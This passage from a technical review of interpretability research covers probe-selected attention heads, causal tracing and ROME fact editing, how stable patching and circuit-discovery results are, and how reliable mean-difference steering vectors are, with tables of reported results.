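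Wang and Veitch suggest that the first comparison favored the probe-chosen heads because the ranking and the vector come from the same activations. Where a probe separates the classes poorly, the mean difference is mostly noise. The ranking may therefore find heads with a usable mean difference, which are not necessarily the heads responsible for truthfulness. This fits the results of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, whose rankings helped much less when the edit was learned through training.

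Each trained edit changes the outputs of the chosen heads, but its strength at each token depends on the outputs of all heads in the same layer. An edit to a single head can therefore use information that the head itself lacks. The experiment shows that edits in many places can produce truthful answers, so a successful edit doesn't establish where the behavior is located. It doesn't show that all heads have the same function in the unedited model.

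Probe rankings can also be a poor guide to where to steer with ordinary mean differences. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering the heads that best distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning did little for accuracy on math questions and sometimes lowered it. Choosing heads by how much their mean difference shifted the next-token logits improved accuracy in three models. This result is more encouraging for correctness vectors than Nwadike and colleagues' result, but the problems were much shorter than a written search.

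How much probes and steering disagree can depend on the model. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. In one, MDLM, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In another, SEDD, steering changed the output by up to 90.8 percentage points at layers 8 to 10, where probes also did well, and by 38.8 points at layers 5 to 7.

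### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

The argument over whether localization helps with intervention began with stored facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. A model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token, usually over several neighboring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

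$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, activations restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})}{P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{no noise}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})}$$

On average, the decisive activations were in MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. The same work introduced ROME, which edits one weight matrix in an MLP block so that the model gives a new answer. Unlike steering, this changes the model permanently. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and the layers where they carried over best to new wordings were roughly those that tracing had identified. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored.

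Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to insert a false answer at several different layers. They measured the success of an edit as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

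In GPT-J, the size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit at that layer works, though it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score, the measure of edit success, was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing them at layer 6 still worked.

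Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other editing goals, and for these the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. The goals included erasing a fact and strengthening one, where knowing the fact's location ought to help. The tracing effect still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to recover the right answer from a noised subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

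Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers add to the residual stream. If layers 16 to 20 add 3 to the logit of the true answer, an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of a false one can make the model give the false answer without changing the stored fact. They sum up the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, since swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins its performance, and they leave it as a hypothesis.

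The original comparison and this one can both be right. If most facts trace to the early and middle layers, and edits generally work well there, the two averages will match, even when a particular fact's tracing result does not indicate where to edit it. Hase and colleagues also grant that tracing helped identify the MLP blocks and the last subject token as important, but they object to using it to choose a layer.

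### What later editing studies found

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with editing success across layers. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where editing still worked in layers past those with the strongest tracing effects. Tracing agreed closely with gradient scores and knockouts in both models, so unreliable localization does not seem to explain the weak correlation in Dream. The layers used for editing were chosen by testing them directly.

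*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a better match, with more successful and more specific edits at the layers and word positions that had larger tracing effects. For models that handle images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found only a small advantage for tracing. Editing the layers chosen by tracing succeeded 95.22% of the time, against 94.77% for editing the last three. Tracing scored higher on a stricter test of whether the edit carried over to related questions (75.01 against 70.90), but lower on a stricter test of whether it left other knowledge alone (17.43 against 19.83). The last three layers are also a weak baseline, because Hase and colleagues found that early and middle layers were the better fixed choice.

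These comparisons mostly concern which layers work best overall, so they don't contradict the finding about individual facts. Tracing results for a single fact can also be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. This result comes from a handful of prompts, but it is a good reason not to choose which layer to edit from a single prompt. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, usually by averaging over many facts and editing a block of neighboring layers, as in *Moir* (2026). Instruction tuning can change even these averages, and in one Qwen3 model it shifted the peak from layer 8 to layer 14.

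### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different questions as one. Hase and colleagues distinguish where a model carries information from where changing the model works. A third question, from the steering results, is what side effects the change has.

| Question | A direct test | A result that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model carry information that it uses? | Patch activations between natural prompts | An edit succeeds at some layer |
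| Where does changing the model work? | Apply the same kind of edit at many places | Patching has a large effect at some place |
| Where does changing it work with few side effects? | Compare side effects at equal success | The edit touches only a few heads |

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an extreme case of the difference between the first two. Suppose an activation has the same value for every input. It carries no information about the input, so patching it from one prompt to another never changes anything. Adding a vector to it might still change the output, because later layers may respond to values that never normally occur. The activation would then be useful for steering, but it would not show how the model normally produces the behavior. The dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described works in a similar way.

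A location in a model can also carry information without responding to patching, as the middle-layer CLS token did in Huang and Chang's image model. A behavior may depend on several neighboring layers at once, which is why Bajwa and Poesio steered blocks of layers.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, put success and side effects into one training objective. They wanted interventions that change the model's choice between two answers, leave the probabilities of other tokens alone and act in few places. Instead of adding a vector, they multiply each activation by a learned number:

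$$h \leftarrow h\,(1 + \beta\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is learned separately for each place in the model, and $\beta$ sets the strength and sign. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, scaling needs 912 learned numbers, while learning a full vector at each place needs about 1.46 million. On two simple tasks, scaling changed the answers about as well as learned vectors did, with similar effects on other tokens, and acted in fewer places. When the researchers retrained the vectors, their directions differed each time, but the places where they changed the activations' length were more consistent. Even so, Stoehr and colleagues say that a successful intervention isn't enough to show where a behavior is located, since intervening elsewhere might work equally well.

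### Choosing heads by the words they promote

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, use a different ranking, based on what a head writes. Their method, LocUS (September 2026), starts from a list of words linked to the behavior, such as "stupid", "hate" and "idiot" for toxicity. The model's final matrix has a vector for each of these words. LocUS tries to rebuild each head's outputs $Y$ from up to 50 of these vectors, using the same 50 for every example, and scores the head by how much of its output they account for:

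$$e(h) = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - UC \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

Here $U$ contains the word vectors and $C$ contains the amount of each one. LocUS keeps heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average, which is at most about 5% of them. It then takes the mean difference at each chosen head and keeps only the part along directions linked to the listed words. This should also remove confounding differences in topic or format, unless they involve the same words.

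Tallini and colleagues compared LocUS with a mean difference at every layer and with inference-time intervention on the same number of heads. Toxicity is a rate and sycophancy is a rating from 0 to 100, and lower scores are better.

| Task and model | No steering | Mean difference, all layers | Inference-time intervention | LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 0.237 | 0.060 | 0.102 | 0.020 |
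| Toxicity, DeepSeek-7B | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.026 |
| Toxicity, Llama-8B | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.145 | 0.020 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 |

LocUS also performed best in all three models on a third task, turning positive film reviews negative. Most of the gain came from the choice of heads. Restricting the vector to the word directions made a smaller difference and mainly protected MMLU scores. Tallini and colleagues say LocUS outperforms probes because many heads contain readable information about a property, but only a few write strongly toward the words that express it.

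The comparison somewhat favors LocUS, because its intervention strength was tuned on validation data, while inference-time intervention used the range of strengths from its original publication. The toxicity and sentiment scores also come from classifiers, which can respond strongly to individual words. LocUS targets such words directly, so some of its success on these behaviors may come from removing them. On sycophancy, which a language model judged, the results were less consistent, and no method helped in Llama-8B. Tallini and colleagues say that LocUS suits only behaviors that show up as a difference in vocabulary, but sycophantic and honest answers may use much the same words.

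LocUS scores only a head's direct path to the output and ignores its effects through later layers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) suggests that this shortcut can work well. When a model faced conflicting instructions, steering the heads chosen by their direct contribution to the output worked about as well as steering those chosen with the full gradient. Steering all the other heads instead was sometimes worse than not steering.

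### Measuring the side effects

LocUS kept MMLU scores nearly unchanged, while the small sets of heads in Generative Causal Mediation lowered them. This is partly because Tallini and colleagues allowed only intervention strengths that kept at least 99% of the original MMLU score on validation data. Fluency suffered instead. They measured it by perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and allowed perplexity to double. In DeepSeek-7B, the intervention that greatly reduced sycophancy raised perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4, close to the limit.

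Neither MMLU nor perplexity is a reliable check on the quality of a steered model's text. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two models toward personas such as "evil" and "humorous" and had a language model rate the coherence of the text. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably track the loss of coherence either.

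They looked for a smaller place to steer using mean differences alone. The direction of the persona vector in the residual stream changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed stable, so they ranked the heads in that layer by

$$s_i = v_i \cdot v_{\text{attention}}, \qquad v_{\text{attention}} = \sum_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the mean difference in what head $i$ adds to the residual stream. The scores add up to the squared length of the whole layer's vector, so each one gives a head's share of it. Three heads stood out in each model, and they were the same three for every persona. This ranking measures only what the heads write, but steering confirmed that they also affect the output.

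Steering only those three heads preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues compared the two by plotting persona strength against coherence over a range of settings. This is a fairer test than comparing side effects at one strength, because a method can appear to have few side effects only because it changes the behavior less. Tallini and colleagues tested the three-head method at its published strengths and found that it left fluency almost unchanged in most cases, but usually changed the target behavior less than steering with a mean difference at every layer.

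## Indirect objects and year comparisons: how stable patching results are

A researcher who repeats a patching analysis with slightly different prompts may get a different list of components. Much of the evidence about this comes from two small tasks that GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, does well:

- In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".
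- In the greater-than task, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 45.

### The replacement activation and the output score

A component's indirect effect depends on the prompt, the replacement activation and the output score. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda gave an early demonstration of how much these choices matter. They corrupted prompts using either token swaps or noise. A token swap replaces a key word with a similar one, here the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Noise corruption adds random noise to the word's vector, as in causal tracing.

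GPT-2 Small has three name mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. On the original prompts, they put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they work the same way, with the roles of the two names reversed. After noise, they put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that control the name movers fully recovered the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, in which case the patching effects would partly reflect that state.

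For greater-than, the swap changes the last two digits of the starting year to 01. Scored by logit difference, each corruption method picked out five heads that help with the task (7.10 means head 10 in layer 7):

- Token swap: 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4
- Noise: 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4

A common measure of agreement between two lists is the Jaccard index, the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries:

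$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

These lists share three of the seven heads that appear in either, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Two equally long lists that share half their entries would score only 0.33 on this index. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads from the two methods as mostly disjoint. That description fits better when patching is measured by the probability of a correct year, because the swap then finds three helpful heads, noise finds seven, and the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25.

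Another weakness of probability as a score is that it can miss heads that work against the right answer. After the swap, GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. A head counted as detected only if its effect was below about −0.027, and one head known to be harmful reached only −0.022. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected this head.

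The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" changes which name appears twice, and patching then missed at least two of the three name movers under every score. Replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, while keeping the second "John", changes the names that the heads have to copy, and patching then found all three in most cases.

These choices also affect the earlier results on stored facts. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as token swaps did. Restoring several neighboring layers together, which is standard in causal tracing, gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as adding up the layers' separate effects. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, token swaps produced peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps and the logit difference where possible.

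Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a continuous range of replacement activations instead of one. A circuit search often keeps some components and sets the rest to zero or to their average. Hadad and colleagues required the circuit's output to stay close to the full network's for every value the other components could take over a region of inputs:

$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = a) - f_G(x) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every reachable } a$$

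Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. On four image datasets, circuits found by patching with zeros or averages met this condition in only 33% to 63% of cases. When verification software checked the condition during the search, every circuit met it, and the circuits were about the same size. However, each search took 3 to 90 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual methods. The networks were also small vision models. The guarantee is only that a circuit works, and other circuits may work equally well.

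### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much it varies. They score the connections between components, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections.

The exact effect of each connection varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. Attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean, so the estimate adds error to effects that already vary.

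An average can be reliable even when effects vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is a fraction $k$ of the mean, the average over $n$ independent prompts has a relative error of about $k/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, this is 5% for the exact effects and 10% or more for the estimates. But when a researcher uses a cutoff to choose connections, even small errors in the scores can replace one connection with another. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one can enter the circuit. If their errors are independent, the weaker one is chosen about a quarter of the time with 5% errors and more than a third of the time with 10% errors.

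Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure the effect on whole circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They repeated the full search on each dataset, using a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps, and compared every pair of circuits. The table gives the average overlap between circuits and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts where the circuit and the full model give different answers. It also includes a third task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

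| Task | Model | Jaccard overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
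| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The average overlap was 0.561, and only one row reaches 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. That row is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the agreement circuits they list for GPT-2 Small under similar settings each contain only one connection.

They also conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. This is hard to judge because, on indirect objects, the Llama circuits disagree with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, so they don't explain the behavior. Some are also very small. In the instruction-tuned model, seven combinations of settings gave circuits of only 3 to 12 connections, and replacing one connection out of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75. The greater-than results are better evidence of instability,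 since those circuits match the model on about 79% of prompts but overlap by only 0.33 to 0.42.

Circuits were more stable when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they used the bootstrap. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than individual connections are to resampling. But a bootstrap average should vary about as much as the average of a fresh sample of the same size, so resampling alone shouldn't produce such a gap. The circuits also differed in quality. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with newly generated data. The datasets or the searches probably differed in some other way.

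Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed had an even larger effect. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with circuit errors of 0.19 and 0.20.

Better estimates can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that another estimator, CEAP, found circuits that were more stable on the same three tasks and reproduced the model's behavior about as well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that resampled the scores and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Together with two other changes to how connections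 were selected, this gave some of the closest matches to the full model on indirect objects, but it did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B.

### Different circuits with similar performance

The strongest reply to the pessimistic reading came in June 2026, when Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether circuits with different connections do different things. They used a copying task in which the model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the original five again, and must produce the target. The rule stayed the same throughout, but the words varied in how often they occur in the training data. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, and a fifth sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

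They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran three searches for each condition, each on a fresh sample of words, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, measures the effect of patching directly instead of estimating it from gradients. It starts from the whole network and replaces one connection's signal at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently removes that connection.

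| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions | Transfer of band-specific connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

The first two columns show that the lists are unstable here as well. In the 1.4B model, two searches within the same band agree only slightly more than two searches from different bands.

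To compute the last column, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared for only one band. They then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on that band. A value near 100% means that the supposedly specialized connections help almost as much on the other conditions as on their own band. Adding the same number of random connections hardly helped. Within a band, a circuit found by one search did about as well on another search's test data as on its own.

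The connections found in all five conditions are often not enough to recover the circuit's performance (fourth column). But in the models larger than 70M, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of it. The conditions therefore share a large part of the circuit, though no single search can identify that part.

A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Connections specific to one band transferred at 94% to 99%, and connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

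The circuits were only partly interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rarer-word circuits being larger and including most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Measured transfer also depends on what replaces the removed signals. In the 1.4B model, it fell from 97% to 66% when averages were used instead of values from a corrupted prompt. Using averages had also reduced the shared core's accuracy to almost zero, so the 66% figure is hard to interpret.

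### Redundant routes and backup heads

Redundancy can explain how one model yields several working circuits, because a tiny difference in one measurement can determine which of two redundant connections the search keeps. Suppose connections A and B can each produce the answer alone, and the search removes any connection whose removal changes the output by less than 0.010. In one sample of prompts, removing A changes the output by 0.009, so the search removes A and keeps B, which is now essential. In another sample, removing A changes the output by 0.011, so the search keeps A and removes B instead.

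Backup heads can likewise make an important head look unnecessary. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite evidence that when Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways write the same answer to the residual stream in parallel, each using a different part of the text.

They distinguish three possible sources of unstable circuits: noise in the search, several minimal circuits that work equally well, and several independent routes within the model. Their results support the first two but don't settle the third. In the copying task, removing any of the 75 circuits from the full model cut accuracy to 0.44% or less, so the rest of the network did not contain a complete spare route. Any redundancy seems to be only partial, probably with alternative connections around a part that every circuit needs.

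Two circuits can show good transfer even if they compute an answer in different ways. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network whose output always equals its second input, $x_2$. One component carries $x_2$ directly. Two others carry $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, and combining them cancels $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$. The single component and the pair are both perfect circuits, with no overlap.

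Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also copied the whole residual stream at the final token between prompts from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. But patching worked best in late layers, and in two of these models it worked best in the last layer, where a patch mostly carries over the finished answer. Which heads the conditions share is better evidence for a single mechanism. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that attended from the final token to the target, as copying requires, were among those shared by all five conditions.

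### Scoring connections or whole components

A head may send its output to dozens of later components, but a circuit may include only one of those connections. Scoring by connection keeps only that one, while scoring by component keeps them all, including those the search rejected.

Scoring whole components instead of individual connections makes an incomplete circuit look much better. Bayat Makou and colleagues used both methods to score the connections found in all five conditions. Scoring whole components raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 points in the 1.4B model, from about 12% to about 97%. Someone who scored only whole components would have concluded that this small core was almost complete.

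Whole components can still be the right unit if the claim is only about which heads matter. A high score for a set of heads is not evidence that they are connected in a particular way, and two circuits can share most of their heads but connect them differently.

### A control with two real mechanisms

To check whether the transfer tests could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicated which rule to follow. One rule required the model to copy a token from the prompt, while the other required it to look up the answer to the final token in a memorized table and ignore the rest of the prompt.

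Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads in the later layers impaired copying and preserved the memorized answers, while disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers checked this before searching for circuits, so they knew the two rules relied on different components.

Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they differ this much.

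The search could still miss subtler differences between bands. It makes one decision per connection for all token positions, so it can't detect when two bands use the same connection at different positions. In the copying task, the smallest band-specific advantage it could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

### What an unstable list implies about the mechanism

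An unstable list is a good reason to doubt claims about individual connections or components. In the 1.4B Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three searches within a band. After one search, a researcher can't tell which connections are necessary and which ones the search kept by chance. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur is a reasonable remedy, though it can take a lot of compute. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

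Instability is much weaker evidence that the model uses several mechanisms. Two circuits can have a low overlap because one contains the other and they differ in size. For example, a circuit of 50 connections inside one of 100 has an overlap of only 0.5. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for indirect objects from different random seeds had a median overlap of 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit's connections appeared in the larger one. The top causal heads and the top concept heads also have almost no overlap, but that is a separate issue because those rankings measure different properties.

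Finding the same components repeatedly doesn't show that they form a mechanism specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks and, with one scoring method, found identical sets of components for indirect objects and Boolean logic in a Gemma-2 model, but circuits made of individual neurons barely overlapped between most tasks. Large components that are found repeatedly may just be parts that the model uses for almost everything.

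Some differences between circuits do matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on different versions of the same task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for one pair of versions of a task about linking entities, the first version's circuit recovered 39% of the model's performance on the second, while the second version's own circuit recovered 93%. The second version's circuit also fell short on the first, by 12 percentage points. The copying circuits mostly did not fail in this way.

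Differences between circuits can also accompany differences in the full model's behavior. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, and compared the rankings of the model's connections across types. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition should not have such a gap. This evidence is a correlation, but it gives more reason to suspect that the model processes the two kinds of problem differently than low overlap between circuits would alone.

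The connections in a circuit can also vary more than a steering vector built from them. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples of contrasting prompts had overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77, while the resulting steering vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

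## Multiple-choice behavior tests: how stable mean-difference vectors are

Much of the evidence on the stability of mean-difference vectors comes from multiple-choice questions about a model's behavior, because each question provides one contrast pair and one clear output score. The vector often barely changes when researchers resample the questions. However, the activation differences for individual pairs can point in very different directions, and adding the vector to the model's activations can shift the score in the wrong direction on many test questions.

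### Why an average can be stable

Suppose the difference between the two activations in pair $i$ is

$$d_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu$ is the mean difference over an unlimited supply of such pairs and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise specific to that pair. Let $r$ be the average squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of $\mu$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise is usually almost perpendicular to $\mu$, so a single difference has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{1+r}$ with it. If that cosine is 0.2, then $r = 24$, so the noise has 24 times the squared length of the mean.

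Averaging $n$ pairs leaves $\mu$ unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by $n$:

$$\cos(\bar{d}_n, \mu) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/n}}$$

Two averages from separate samples both contain noise, so their cosine with each other is lower, about $1/(1 + r/n)$. For $r = 24$:

| Pairs in each average | Cosine with the true mean | Cosine between two separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
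| 10 | 0.542 | 0.294 |
| 100 | 0.898 | 0.806 |
| 250 | 0.955 | 0.912 |

Two individual differences are therefore almost perpendicular, while two averages of 250 are nearly parallel.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and that their noise spreads over many dimensions. If 250 pairs are 25 rewordings of each of ten questions, the average may be little more stable than one from ten pairs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a similar result for a case where only one side of the contrast varies. When a fixed set of concept examples is compared with $N$ random examples, the total variance of the mean difference falls as $1/N$. Anything peculiar to the fixed examples stays in the vector, however large $N$ is.

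Researchers don't know $\mu$, but they can split their pairs into random halves and compare the mean-difference vectors of the halves. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.91 between halves for nearly all its vectors. The exceptions were the image vectors for emotion and spatial concepts in two models, which had cosines of 0.45 to 0.84. Under the same assumptions as before, a cosine of $\rho$ between halves implies that the vector from all the pairs has a cosine of $\sqrt{2\rho/(1+\rho)}$ with the true mean. This is about 0.98 for a $\rho$ of 0.91 and 0.79 for a $\rho$ of 0.45.

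Even a perfectly estimated mean difference can be far from the difference within an individual pair. Im and Li prove that the mean difference minimizes average squared error, but they note that this does not guarantee a small error on any single example. With $r = 24$, the average squared distance between a negative activation and its positive partner is $25\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Adding $\mu$ to the negative activation lowers this to $24\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, only a 4% reduction.

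### More pairs do not remove a shared confound

A confound can make a mean-difference vector look more stable. If every pair also contains the same unwanted difference $b$, such as a change of topic or format, the average approaches $\mu + b$. Suppose $b$ is as long as $\mu$ and perpendicular to it, with the same noise as before. Two separate averages of 250 pairs then have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, up from 0.91 without the confound. But each has a cosine of only 0.69 with $\mu$, and unlimited data would raise this to just 0.71.

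*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found this kind of inflated agreement in a speech model. It built emotion directions from recordings of ten speakers, and roughly a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from the shared voices. When the two directions in each comparison came from different speakers, anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, while happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Sadness was much more distinct, and its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than with any other emotion. These margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it couldn't, so a vector's similarity to itself is more informative when compared with its similarity to vectors for other concepts.

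### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave early evidence that a positive average effect can hide large differences between individual questions. They used 40 datasets, most written by a language model, on subjects such as political views, personality and willingness to be shut down. They built each vector from the activations at the answer letter and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

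Their output score is the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. They fit a line to this score across the seven strengths and call its slope the steerability. A negative slope means that steering makes the model favor the intended behavior less.

Slopes varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half were negative. In one dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, most questions clustered around a high positive slope. Poorly steerable datasets more often had two clusters, sometimes with one at a negative slope.

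For small strengths, the slope on question $i$ is approximately $g_i \cdot v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $g_i$ is the gradient of that question's score. Because $g_i$ varies across questions while $v$ is fixed, collecting more pairs can stabilize $v$ without helping on questions where $g_i \cdot v$ is negative.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering pushed the model away from the intended behavior on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

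### Answer-position and wording biases

Tan and colleagues traced part of this variation to the answer format. They had balanced the training pairs so that "A" and "B" expressed the behavior equally often, as did "Yes" and "No" where these were the options. Even so, in many datasets steering was easier toward one letter or word than the other.

The preferred letter depended on the dataset, and was "B" for one about accepting new goals and "A" for one about self-awareness. "Yes" was generally easier to steer toward than "No", with exceptions. In some datasets these biases accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

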